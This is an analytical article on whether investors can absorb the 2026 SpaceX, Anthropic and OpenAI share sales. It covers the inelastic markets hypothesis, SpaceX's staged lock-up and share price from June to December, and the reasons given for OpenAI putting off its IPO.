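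Ritter's study of companies that listed between 1980 and 2024, cited by The Economist, also gives some support to the other side. Over the three years after its first day of trading, the average new stock returned 20 percentage points less than the market. Companies that listed at more than 40 times their revenue lagged by 58 points, and SpaceX listed at over 90 times its 2025 revenue. These low returns don't imply a shortage of money, because investors can have ample money for a share and still pay too much for it.

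The market strategist Ed Yardeni made the most detailed case that there is enough money, in Yardeni QuickTakes' *Is There Enough IPO Money On Planet Earth To Fund SpaceX?* His first point was that when a company worth $1.8 trillion lists, the total value of the stock market appears to jump by $1.8 trillion, but investors only have to pay for the 4% or so that it sells. He is right, and headlines about $4 trillion of IPOs made the problem look some twenty times larger than it was.

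Yardeni next argued that the IPO market had supplied $232 billion in the 12 months to April and more than $450 billion in 2021. These numbers can't be for IPOs alone, because the 2021 figure is nearly as large as the $469 billion that Tunguz and Mealha, both citing the research firm Renaissance Capital, give for the whole decade. Presumably they also include new shares from companies that were already listed. They are still a fair measure of how much new stock investors will buy, but by that measure the three IPOs would nearly double a recent year's issuance, which is less comforting than Yardeni made it sound.

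He also counted on small investors, since 62% of American adults own shares and individual retirement accounts probably hold more than $20 trillion. But households already had a record 47.1% of their financial assets in shares at the end of 2025. That could mean they are enthusiastic about shares, or that they have less room than usual to buy more.

### Does cash on the sidelines help?

Optimists often point to money-market funds, which hold trillions of dollars of savers' cash in very short-term loans to governments and companies. They argue that savers will move this cash into shares if an IPO is attractive enough.

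Suppose a saver takes $1,000 out of a money-market fund and buys new SpaceX shares. SpaceX now has the $1,000 and may well put it into short-term investments until it has a bill to pay. When it pays a chipmaker, the chipmaker has the $1,000. If the saver buys existing shares instead, the previous owner gets the cash. In each case, the money has only changed hands. The total in money-market funds can rise or fall for other reasons, but buying shares does not reduce it.

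So the amount of cash investors hold is weak evidence of how much stock they are about to buy, because there would be about as much cash after they bought as before. Green's question about where the $75 billion would come from also relies on the mistaken idea that buying stock uses up cash. The money stayed in the economy when SpaceX received it.

An IPO changes the mix of things that people own. Afterwards there are more shares in the world, and somebody has to be willing to hold them in place of cash, bonds or other shares. If too few people are willing at today's prices, prices fall until enough are. A company can nearly always sell its shares at some price, so the useful question is what price clears the market, meaning that investors want exactly as many shares as there are.

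OpenAI's latest funding shows how a shortage of investor money can appear as a lower price. The company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but raised the money at 11% less. This is weak evidence of a general shortage, since investors may just have had doubts about OpenAI, and the valuation was still 47% above March's. Anthropic, by contrast, sold more shares than it had proposed, at a price above its range. It proposed on November 10 to sell 825 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), and sold 980 million eight days later.

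### The inelastic markets hypothesis

How far share prices must fall for investors to hold more shares depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which investors increase their holdings when the price drops by 1%. If the elasticity is 10, investors will hold 10% more shares after a 1% fall in price, so a big new supply barely lowers prices. If it is 0.2, they will hold only 0.2% more, and the same supply lowers prices a lot.

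Standard financial theory implies that investors can absorb many new shares with little effect on prices. In this theory, a share is worth the dividends its owner will receive, and new shares from one company don't change the dividends of others. If prices dipped anyway, sensible investors would buy until the dip was gone. Ralph Koijen of the University of Chicago writes in *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (2022) that, in the usual models, prices would rise by less than 1% if a government fund bought 10% of the American stock market.

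Gabaix and Koijen (2023), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimated the elasticity of the whole market at around 0.2, about a hundredth of what standard models imply. By their estimate, the total value of the market rises by about $5 when investors move $1 from bonds into shares, and falls by the same amount when they move $1 out. This is the inelastic markets hypothesis.

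They think the elasticity is so low because institutions hold most shares and have little freedom to change how much of their money is in shares. In a simplified version of their model, a single fund owns every share in the market, 80 shares at $1 each, along with $20 of bonds and cash. The fund must keep 80% of its assets in shares. Companies now issue 0.8 of a new share, an increase of 1%. If the fund buys it for 80 cents, it has $80.80 in shares and $19.20 in bonds and cash, so shares are 80.8% of its assets. The fund tries to sell the excess, but there is nobody else to buy. The price must fall to about 95 cents to bring shares back to 80% of the fund's assets, so a 1% increase in the number of shares cuts the price by almost 5%.

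The issuing companies spend the cash that the fund paid them. If the people who end up with it save it in the same fund, the fund again has $20 of bonds and cash, and the price recovers to 99 cents, reversing most of the fall. This is a more exact form of Ritter's point about recycling. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the recipients do with the cash.

Gabaix and Koijen looked for investors in real markets who would buy shares when they became cheap, and found few. Hedge funds held less than 5% of the market, and they sold during the 2008 crisis when prices were low. Broker-dealers, which trade for themselves as well as for clients, held less than 0.5%. Pension funds and mutual funds kept a fairly steady proportion of their money in shares for decades.

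### How good is the estimate?

This elasticity is hard to measure because buying can raise prices and rising prices can attract buyers. Gabaix and Koijen therefore looked for occasions when one large group of investors bought or sold for reasons of its own. They took quarterly figures from 1993 to 2018 for broad groups, such as pension funds, insurers and foreign investors, and subtracted the movements that the groups had in common. The remaining movements should be specific to each group, and those of a large group are big enough to move the market. They then measured how far prices moved with them. They call this method granular instrumental variables.

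The method is weakest at the subtraction step. If a shared influence stays in the data, such as good economic news that led several groups to buy at once, the method will attribute to the buying a price rise that the news caused. Hahn, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Granular Instrumental Variables* that one set of conditions in a companion paper by Gabaix and Koijen can fail to determine the answer when nobody knows how strongly each group responds to shared influences. They also noted that the data cover only 12 groups, too few for the usual ways of estimating those influences. When they applied their own method to the same question, however, they still found demand to be highly inelastic, and they described the result as "nuanced support" for the hypothesis.

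*Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023), which allows for different groups reacting differently to prices, estimated an elasticity of 0.05, a quarter of Gabaix and Koijen's figure. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who chairs the investment firm Capital Fund Management, started from how traders' orders move prices. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021), he calculated that buying $1 of a company's shares raises its value by on the order of $1, and by more if the stock is volatile. His figure is for single companies, but standard theory predicts almost no effect there either.

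Gabaix and Koijen also list studies that used different evidence, including dividend payments in the United States, the rebalancing of pension funds in Chile and restrictions on IPOs in China. All found that money flowing into or out of a whole market changes its value by more than the amount that flows. The Chinese study is the closest to the 2026 share sales because it deals with the supply of new shares.

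Gabaix and Koijen surveyed economists who had not yet seen their paper, asking how the market's value would change if a fund sold bonds and slowly bought $1 billion of shares. They ran two surveys, with 294 responses in all, and the median answer in both was that it would not change at all.

### What $200 billion would do to prices

If the three IPOs add $200 billion of shares to a $60 trillion market, they increase the supply by 0.33%. With an elasticity of 0.2, share prices would fall by about 1.7% (0.33% divided by 0.2), taking $1 trillion off the value of the market. SpaceX's IPO, Anthropic's IPO and Anthropic's private placement have already raised $205 billion between them.

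Other estimates of the elasticity give very different answers for the same $200 billion.

| Basis for the estimate | Price change per 1% change in supply or demand | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | 0.05% to 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.03% |
| Dividend payments, United States | 1.5% to 2.3% | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| Pension funds, Chile | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| IPO restrictions, China | 2.6% to 6.5% | 0.9% to 2.2% |
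| Gabaix and Koijen | 5% | 1.7% |
| *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* | 20% | 6.7% |

None of these figures include buybacks. If American companies still buy back $1 trillion of shares a year, the total supply of shares shrinks by about $800 billion even after the three IPOs, which still puts upward pressure on prices, but less than before. Share prices could therefore rise all year and still be 1.7% lower than they would have been without the IPOs.

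Buybacks also show that the multiplier can mislead if applied too mechanically. By the same arithmetic, $1 trillion of annual buybacks would lift the market by more than 8% a year, or about 33% using the highest estimate in the table, which is hard to believe. Part of the explanation is that investors expect buybacks, and in Gabaix and Koijen's theory, expected flows move prices less when they occur than surprises do. Newspapers had also been discussing the IPOs for months, so some of the 1.7% was probably in share prices before SpaceX sold anything.

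However, the effect may not spread evenly. Investors who buy Anthropic shares are more likely to sell shares in Nvidia than in a supermarket chain. The Economist estimated that ten AI-related companies made up two-fifths of the S&P 500's $69 trillion value, or about $28 trillion. If all $200 billion of selling fell on those ten, it would equal 0.7% of their value, and a multiplier of 5 would lower their share prices by 3.6%. That estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and a fall of that size would be unpleasant for shareholders but hardly a crash.

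The later sales by insiders could matter more than the IPOs did. Bringing SpaceX and Anthropic up to a 15% float would require selling another $311 billion of shares, which implies a further 2.6% fall in the market if the elasticity is 0.2. The fall would be that large only if the sellers put all their proceeds into something other than shares, such as houses or bonds, because an employee who sells Anthropic shares to buy an index fund takes no money out of the stock market.

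### What would prove each side wrong

Investors have already come up with $200 billion, which some people said they could not do. Others expect the shortage to arrive later, as locked-up shares reach the market. Anthropic's first release of these shares is on December 15, Musk's shares become free to sell in June 2027, and OpenAI hopes to list in the first half of that year. If SpaceX, Anthropic and the older AI stocks keep up with the rest of the market throughout this period, there will be little evidence for a shortage. A fall would be harder to interpret, because disappointing revenue could also cause it, and traders may sell weeks before the release dates, which everybody knows.

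Ritter and Yardeni's argument would be much weaker if companies with fast-growing revenue had to cut their IPO prices sharply or cancel their listings while investors kept paying high prices for AI companies that were already public. It would also be weaker if buybacks largely stopped, because it depends on companies returning far more cash to investors than the IPOs raise. The figure of $1 trillion a year dates from before the technology giants began to cut back.

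The dispute over elasticity is the hardest to settle from these sales. A 1.7% fall spread over several months would be indistinguishable from the market's ordinary movements. Unexpected changes in supply, such as a surprise share sale by a large company, would make a better test. If the market's total value regularly fell by several times the value of the new shares on the day of such announcements and then stayed down, that would be strong evidence against standard theory. Little movement, or a recovery within a few weeks, would be strong evidence against Gabaix and Koijen's view.

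## What did SpaceX's sale in June show?

SpaceX's shares have traded since June 12, so its sale is the only one of the three with almost six months of prices to study. The company received its money within days, but its new shareholders have fared less well. The shares rose by two-thirds in their first days, fell below the offer price about a month later, recovered in September and were below the offer price again in early December.

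### What SpaceX sold

The $75 billion sale valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, according to GovCon Wire's *SpaceX Raises $75B in Record Initial Public Offering*. That valuation is based on the 13.08 billion shares counted in SpaceX's preliminary prospectus, including 1.3 billion that Elon Musk can vote but may never fully own. He gets full ownership of one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market capitalisation targets and founds a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The other 302 million depend on further targets and on huge data centres beyond Earth. Without these 1.3 billion shares, SpaceX was worth $1.59 trillion at the IPO price. But the count also leaves out more than 600 million shares that Musk and SpaceX's employees could claim through options and stock awards.

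The prospectus also explains the half-billion-dollar discrepancy in SpaceX's proceeds. After costs, the company expected to keep $74.4 billion from the $75 billion sale, or $85.7 billion if the banks used their whole over-allotment option. When the sale closed, SpaceX called the $85.7 billion "gross proceeds", but it is evidently the net figure, and investors paid $86.25 billion. The banks charged nothing on the over-allotment shares and less than 1% on the rest.

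### Why the order book overstated demand

Funds that expect the banks to cut their orders ask for more shares than they want, so the reported orders for twice the shares on offer did not mean that another $75 billion was waiting to be invested. Suppose ten funds each want $10 million of a $100 million offering. If each expects to receive a quarter of its order, it asks for $40 million, and the orders total $400 million. The offering looks four times oversubscribed, although the funds want only the $100 million on offer. A fund can also withdraw its order at no cost until the banks confirm the sale.

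The share price later provided a rough check on those orders. From mid-July, investors whose orders had gone unfilled at $135 could buy the shares for less. Another $75 billion of demand at $135 should have slowed the fall, but the shares fell a further $24. This shows that an order book is a poor guide to demand a month later. It doesn't prove that investors padded their orders in June, since some may have changed their minds as the price fell.

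### The price from June to December

The shares closed their first day at $160.95. Two trading days later, on June 16, they reached their highest close so far, $211.39 (Carter (2026), *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*). At one point in those first days they traded above $225 (Brown (2026), *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225*). On June 23 they briefly touched $147.11 at the opening, below the first day's close (Combs (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*).

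SpaceX's shares fell below the $135 offer price in mid-July. Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock* put the late-July low at about $111, 18% below the offer price and roughly half the June peak. By then, funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index had bought SpaceX shares, but this had not stopped the decline.

The price recovered to $154.72 on September 22, then fell below $135 again on November 20. It was $127.44 a week later, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026), and $132.01 at the close on December 4. At that price, an investor who bought in the IPO had lost 2%, and one who bought at the June 16 close had lost 38%.

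### Company news and wider market moves

SpaceX's fall on November 20 is the clearest case of a drop caused by company news. Its shares lost 5% that morning while the wider market was little changed. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk*, connected the drop to reports that lenders objected to Musk's plan to launch AI chips into orbit. Those chips were the security for their loans and would be hard to repossess there. Bond buyers were also demanding a steep premium.

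On December 4, by contrast, investors were selling space and AI stocks in general before the market opened, and SpaceX fell less than most of them. It was down 2.52%, while the smaller space companies Rocket Lab and AST SpaceMobile were both down 4.77%, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*美股太空概念股盘前普跌，SpaceX跌2.52%*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Oracle, which rents out computing power, was down 4.91% and Lumentum, which makes optical parts, was down 6.62%.

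The biggest fall is harder to explain. From June 16 to late July, the shares lost almost half their value, far more than any general market decline could account for. One piece of company news came on June 23, eight days after the IPO closed, when SpaceX (2026) priced its first public bond sale, borrowing $25 billion at interest rates from 5.35% for five years to 6.65% for thirty. Shareholders may have read this as a sign that the IPO money wouldn't last long. But the price had already been falling for a week, and borrowing doesn't dilute shareholders as another share sale would.

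Good news didn't keep the price up either. In October SpaceX reported its first operating profit as a public company and forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Six weeks later the shares were below the IPO price. Investors had perhaps expected even more. Carter calculated that, at the forecast revenue and the third quarter's profit margin, SpaceX would still be worth almost 85 times its yearly operating profit after tax.

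The remaining explanations are the lock-up and the small float, which exaggerates price movements in both directions. Nicolas Owens, the Morningstar analyst who covers SpaceX, thought much of the summer slump might come from investors anticipating the shares that insiders would soon be free to sell. He already considered the stock overvalued, which was another possible explanation.

### The staged lock-up

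Companies including Airbnb, DoorDash, Reddit and Snowflake have shortened the usual 180-day lock-up or staggered its release dates to soften the effect on the share price, according to Fortune (2026). Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, which researches IPOs, told Morningstar that SpaceX's series of releases was the longest his firm had ever seen.

SpaceX divided its existing shareholders into two groups. The first held about 4.7 billion shares and could sell them in stages between August 6 and December 8. The second, Musk and certain other large holders, agreed to keep 7.8 billion shares off the market into 2027. While their shares are restricted, neither group may hedge by betting against the stock or buying insurance against a fall in its price.

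Two of the release dates depended on when SpaceX published its results, and the first group's other dates were fixed in advance. The table shows the most that holders could sell at each stage. The fourth column compares all shares released so far, including those sold in the IPO, with the 639 million from the IPO alone.

| Date | What set the date | Shares released | Total against the IPO | A price near that time |
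|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | IPO | 639m | 1.0 times | $161 (June 12) |
| August 6 | Second-quarter results | 912m | 2.4 times | $117 (August 5) |
| August 20, September 9 and 10 | Fixed | 697m | 3.5 times | $155 (September 22) |
| September 24 | Fixed | 328m | 4.0 times | $148 (September 23) |
| October 9 | Fixed | 328m | 4.5 times | $146 (October 20, estimated) |
| October 22 | Third-quarter results | 1,300m | 6.6 times | $145 (October 28) |
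| October 24 | Fixed | 328m | 7.1 times | $145 (October 28) |
| December 8 | Fixed | 798m | 8.3 times | $132 (December 4) |

The prospectus put the number of shares that would become tradable on August 6 at 912 million, or about 7% of all SpaceX shares. This was 20% of the first group's shares, excluding those of directors and other holders with influence over the company. The tradable supply rose to 2.4 times the IPO's, and didn't reach four times until September 24. Brown had expected it to "more than quadruple" on August 6, having taken the 20% to apply to the whole company.

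Holders could have sold another 456 million shares on August 6 if the stock had closed at $175.50 or more on at least five of the ten trading days up to the August 4 results. The stock fell far short of that condition, so the August shares were held back until December 8, increasing that day's release from 328 million shares to 798 million. In practice, the price test moved these shares from one weak period to another, since the price was below $135 again by early December.

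Among the second group, only Musk has to wait the full 366 days. The others can start selling after SpaceX publishes its fourth-quarter results, and can sell the last of their shares after the results for the second quarter of 2027. The lockup on Musk's 6.4 billion shares ends on June 12, 2027, though he has said he doesn't plan to sell. SEC rules would also limit how fast he could sell. In any three months, an insider selling in the open market can generally sell no more than 1% of the class of shares or the average week's trading volume, whichever is greater. At early December's trading volume, the limit would be about 470 million shares, so he would need more than three years to sell everything. He could avoid the limit by having SpaceX register his shares for a public sale, which he and other early investors can request.

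### What happened when holders could sell

On August 6 holders became free to sell shares worth almost $107 billion at the previous day's price of about $117. That was more than SpaceX had raised in its IPO. Owens expected holders to sell most of these shares, because they had paid very little for them and had owned them for years. The price stayed below $135 that day. By September 22 the shares had gained about a third, even though holders had become free to sell 1.6 billion of them since the start of August.

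Bouchaud's rough rule is that selling $1 of a company's shares lowers its value by about $1. By that rule, SpaceX's value could have fallen by 7% if holders had sold all the shares released on August 6. Perhaps they sold much less, traders had already pushed the price down in July, or good news about the company outweighed the selling. We can't tell which from the price alone.

SpaceX's shares fell 4.1% to about $148 by midday on September 23, the day before another release of shares. Investors had traded only 60 million shares by then, compared with a daily average of 105 million at the time (Byerly, 2026, *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Trading Down 4.1%*), so there was no rush to sell before the new supply arrived.

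October 22 looks more like the textbook case, in which the price falls when more shares can be sold. Holders of 1.3 billion shares became free to sell, about 197 million shares changed hands and the price fell by about 9%. The newly freed holders could have sold at most about 15% of those shares that day, even if they made every sale. But SpaceX had published its results two days earlier, and investors may still have been reacting to its spending plans or to Starlink's disappointing subscriber growth. When a company ties a release to its results, the news and the new shares arrive almost together, which makes it hard for researchers to separate their effects.

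The fall doesn't seem to have lasted. Six days later the shares were at $145.23, close to their estimated price of $146 on October 20. Either the price recovered quickly, or the drop on October 22 mostly cancelled a rise after the results.

The December 8 release is worth about $105 billion at the December 4 price, or more than eight days of average trading. A lawyer quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2026) warned in May that staggering the dates "doesn’t eliminate the impact, just redistributes it". That seems right about the number of shares, but staggering could still reduce the effect on the price, because buyers have months to find the money and can see how much insiders sell at each stage.

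### What earlier lock-ups did to prices

Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-up agreements in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001). Over the three days around the end of a lock-up, the average stock returned 1.5 percentage points less than would otherwise have been expected. Trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies financed by venture capitalists, who sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders.

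Even a 1.5% fall is puzzling, because investors know the date in advance. Traders who expect a drop should sell earlier, so the price should already have fallen by then. Field and Hanka found only limited support for the explanations they considered.

SpaceX's 9% fall on October 22 was six times that average, but one fall in such a volatile stock is weak evidence of a release's usual effect. The stock rose 7% on July 21 after seven days of losses (Quartz, 2026), and fell 5% on the November morning when lenders' doubts became public. Volume hasn't followed the pattern so far either. It averaged 94 million shares a day in early December, somewhat less than in September, although the number of tradable shares had about doubled. The September average may include some of the heavy trading in June, which would hide an increase.

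Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson's *DotCom Mania* (2003) concerns a period more like 2026, the internet boom of the late 1990s. They argued that optimists could set prices almost by themselves because insiders with doubts couldn't sell until their lock-ups ended, and other doubters had trouble borrowing shares to bet against the stocks. As lock-ups ended, both groups could act on their doubts, and internet stocks' average returns over the following months were as much as 33% below those of comparable investments, depending on the method. Ofek and Richardson linked the crash of 2000 to the unprecedented number of lock-ups that ended around that time.

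SpaceX fits part of this account. Its price peaked in the first week, when the fewest shares were available and doubters found it hardest to bet against the stock. But the steepest fall came before any insider could sell, and the price rose by a third during the first seven weeks of releases. Traders might have sold early because they saw the releases coming. That would explain the fall in July, but not why they were so wrong about August and September. Better profits are the obvious explanation, but if they caused the rise, news about the business mattered more than the supply of shares.

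The dot-com comparison may become more useful in 2027. The first group will be free to sell all its shares by December 8, but holders who can't will still own most of the company. If SpaceX's results hold up but its shares keep underperforming those of similar companies as those holders become free to sell, Ofek and Richardson's explanation will look much stronger.

### The money and the price

The sale showed that investors could supply SpaceX with $85.7 billion at once, and the company kept all of it when the share price later fell. It is less clear that investors paid a sensible price. Selling the same number of shares would have raised about $15 billion less at late July's price of $111, and about $2 billion less at the December 4 price. The offering price of $135 was therefore closer to the December price than the $200 or more that investors paid in mid-June. The bankers who set the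 offering price seem to have judged the shares' value better than the people who bought that week, although SpaceX would have had to sell for less if it had waited a month.

A low share price can still make purchases more expensive for SpaceX, because it pays for some of them in shares. Its agreement with Cursor set a price of $60 billion, payable in stock. That takes 444 million new shares at $135 each, but 541 million at $111. SpaceX had also agreed to give the satellite company EchoStar 262 million shares as partial payment for radio spectrum. At the IPO price, the two deals require more new shares than SpaceX sold to the public in June. The fall in SpaceX's shares was also a warning to OpenAI, which was still deciding when to sell its own.

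## Why did OpenAI put off its listing?

On June 25, less than two weeks after SpaceX went public, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027 rather than 2026. Its advisers had warned that volatile technology stocks could put small investors off the IPO, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). The warning covered technology stocks in general, but SpaceX, whose shares had just fallen steeply, was an obvious example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was pressing for a $1 trillion valuation. He had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

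OpenAI had never announced a date, and by late June it had held no meetings with prospective IPO investors. When it disclosed its draft filing on June 8, it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Investors had still expected a listing soon. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13% on news of the delay.

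Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on September 11, in an interview that Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety". That week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned with a public warning that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Calls to slow AI development followed. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, described Altman's answer as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

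Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure to list and would do so when the business was ready and the mood in society was right. The full headline of Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) goes further than the remarks it quotes, saying the markets weren't to blame for the delay. A business that isn't ready could well have financial reasons to wait.

### The autumn funding round

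Less than three weeks after the interview, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted $30 billion from private investors (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). The company was asking for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It gave investors until Friday, October 30, to commit, and some committed less than planned. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and CNBC confirmed this the next day (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*). The $1.25 trillion is a post-money valuation, which includes the cash being raised. If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, investors will have valued the company at $1.23 trillion before the new cash.

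On December 1, a month after the targets were lowered, the Financial Times reported that the round was still open and that OpenAI, having given investors more time, was struggling to add to the roughly $11 billion it had secured. Faisal (2026) gives a fuller account of the report in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. The report relied on six people familiar with the fundraising. One adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown any interest, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

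| Date | Sum sought | Valuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $8.3bn | $300bn | Orders reportedly five times the sum |
| March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | Closed |
| June 2026 | IPO, no sum announced | $1tn or more, reportedly | Not attempted |
| September 2026 | $30bn | $1.4tn or more | Too little interest |
| October 30, 2026 | up to $20bn | $1.25tn | About $11bn secured |
| December 1, 2026 | up to $20bn | $1.25tn | Still open |

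Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 some early investors complained they couldn't invest as much as they wanted because OpenAI was making room for new backers. They may have asked for more shares than they actually wanted, as investors do in IPOs. Even so, in little more than a year OpenAI went from rationing its shares to extending a deadline.

All of these accounts come from people with something to gain. An investor who tells a newspaper that a round is struggling may want a lower price. OpenAI has reason to prefer a public explanation that doesn't mention its losses.

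### Too little money, or too high a price?

Investors refused to commit $30 billion to OpenAI at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and had committed about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. They might have supplied the full $30 billion at $1 trillion, but there is no sign that OpenAI asked. OpenAI has so far failed to raise the sum it wanted at the valuation it wanted, which is a much smaller problem than being unable to raise the money at any valuation its owners would accept.

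A lower valuation would not have diluted the existing owners much more. If OpenAI sold $20 billion of new shares, the buyers would own 1.6% of the company at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion and 2% at $1 trillion. If it sold $60 billion, they would own 4.8% and 6%, respectively.

Companies also resist a lower price because it reduces the value of the shares that staff already hold and makes any purchase paid for in shares more expensive. If the price falls below that of the previous round, recent investors have a loss on their books and outsiders start asking what went wrong. OpenAI did not face that problem in June. Its last round had valued it at $852 billion, so a listing at $950 billion would still have been a gain for the people who had just invested. If Altman did refuse to list below $1 trillion, he was betting that the price would rise, and on paper he was right, since private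 investors later valued the company at $1.25 trillion.

Press reports and OpenAI's statements suggest four explanations for the delay: a shortage of capital, a dispute over price, OpenAI's finances and structure, and worry about AI safety.

### Was capital short?

A general shortage of investor money for AI seems unlikely, because other AI companies would have struggled too. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in November, counting its private placement, while OpenAI was still looking for its last $9 billion.

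A shortage limited to private funding is more plausible than a general one. Most buyers in an IPO can sell their shares the next day, while buyers in a private round may have to wait years, and many mutual funds and small investors can't take part in private rounds. OpenAI was therefore raising money from a smaller pool than Anthropic, and it had already taken $122 billion from that pool in March. HedgeCo.Net reported that OpenAI planned to approach rich families and individuals, which suggests that the usual institutions weren't going to provide all the money for the round.

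Anthropic may also have drawn money away from OpenAI. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI" (quoted in Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). Some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI almost three weeks before Anthropic priced its shares. Only those investors know whether they were saving money for Anthropic's sale, which they knew was coming, or had compared the two companies and preferred Anthropic. The second explanation would mean that money was available and OpenAI was losing the competition for it.

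The wider market was also falling. AI stocks dropped sharply on the day of the October deadline, in a week when investors were questioning whether spending on data centres would pay off. Part of OpenAI's difficulty that day may have been bad luck.

### Price and the accounts behind it

OpenAI waited while its valuation was too low and raised at least some money once it asked for less, as we would expect if the dispute was over price. Two investors also told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improved, so they thought a sale was possible at some lower price.

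But price alone doesn't explain why, in September, Altman still ruled out a listing in 2026. By then OpenAI was preparing to seek a $1.4 trillion valuation from private investors, well above the $1 trillion he had reportedly held out for. He may have doubted that the public would pay as much as a few private investors might. An IPO of 5% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation would have to raise $62.5 billion, more than three times the sum that OpenAI was having trouble raising privately.

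Investors had particular reason to question the price. In the autumn OpenAI told them that its annualised revenue for September was about $50 billion, after earlier indicating $70 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times the higher figure. Applying the same multiple to the lower figure would reduce the valuation by 29%, to $1 trillion. OpenAI cut its asking price by 11%.

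That may be too harsh, because OpenAI was growing fast. It told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had risen more than 70% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would go from $50 billion to $70 billion in about two months. The correction probably damaged investors' trust in OpenAI's figures more than it lowered their estimate of its size. Landymore reports that investors were already frustrated by how little they could see of its finances.

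OpenAI's losses had not shrunk relative to its revenue either. It made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including shares paid to staff, against $567 million at Anthropic. If OpenAI's annualised revenue grew steadily by 70% over the quarter to reach $50 billion, its revenue for those three months was just under $10 billion. That means it lost roughly $1.40 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.22 in the first quarter. Both ratios are rough because OpenAI hasn't published accounts, but neither suggests it was approaching profit.

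Doubts about OpenAI's price also predate SpaceX's IPO. In April, some of OpenAI's backers were questioning its $852 billion valuation, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). Jai Das, who runs the investment firm Sapphire Ventures and had not invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", after the early web browser company that Microsoft overtook. The volatility in technology stocks in June came too late to cause these doubts, though it may have made them harder to ignore.

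On this explanation, OpenAI would also have been reluctant to publish an S-1 in 2026, because the filing would have let investors compare its losses with Anthropic's much smaller ones. Waiting gives it time to improve the comparison. Its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and it has told investors to expect total revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. If that growth happens, OpenAI could report a good part of it as actual results in an IPO in spring 2027.

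OpenAI's losses can't by themselves explain why it changed its timetable. SpaceX sold its shares after losing $4.9 billion in 2025, and OpenAI already knew about its own losses when it filed its draft in June. But losses lower what investors will pay, so the dispute over price and the weakness of the accounts are largely the same explanation. OpenAI's unusual control by a nonprofit foundation doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since the investors in these reports complained about the valuation, the spending and the lack of information.

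### Safety and public pressure

Altman's stated reason is hard to reconcile with the dates. Eleven weeks before Coxon's resignation set off the September alarm, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. Anthropic, the company Coxon left, still listed in November. If OpenAI had thought it wrong to take large sums from investors at such a time, it would presumably also have waited before asking private investors for $30 billion.

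Altman might answer that raising money from private investors is different from raising it from public ones. Investors in a listed company watch its share price every day and can punish the company for delaying a product to test it. Altman told Vanity Fair in October that OpenAI's mission would come before its share price, and that if the price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). OpenAI and Anthropic were once close to pure research laboratories, with no Wall Street analysts to satisfy (Albergotti, 2026, *The real reason not to IPO*). A company expecting to make expensive safety decisions soon could reasonably want to make them before it had public shareholders.

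That argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had named a safety condition for listing, such as a new law or an agreement between the laboratories. Altman spoke only in general terms of work to do on safety and of cooperation between the industry and governments. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes. If it does so while safety worries are just as serious, they probably did not cause the delay. If it delays again even though investors would pay a price it had been willing to accept, Altman's explanation would be more believable.

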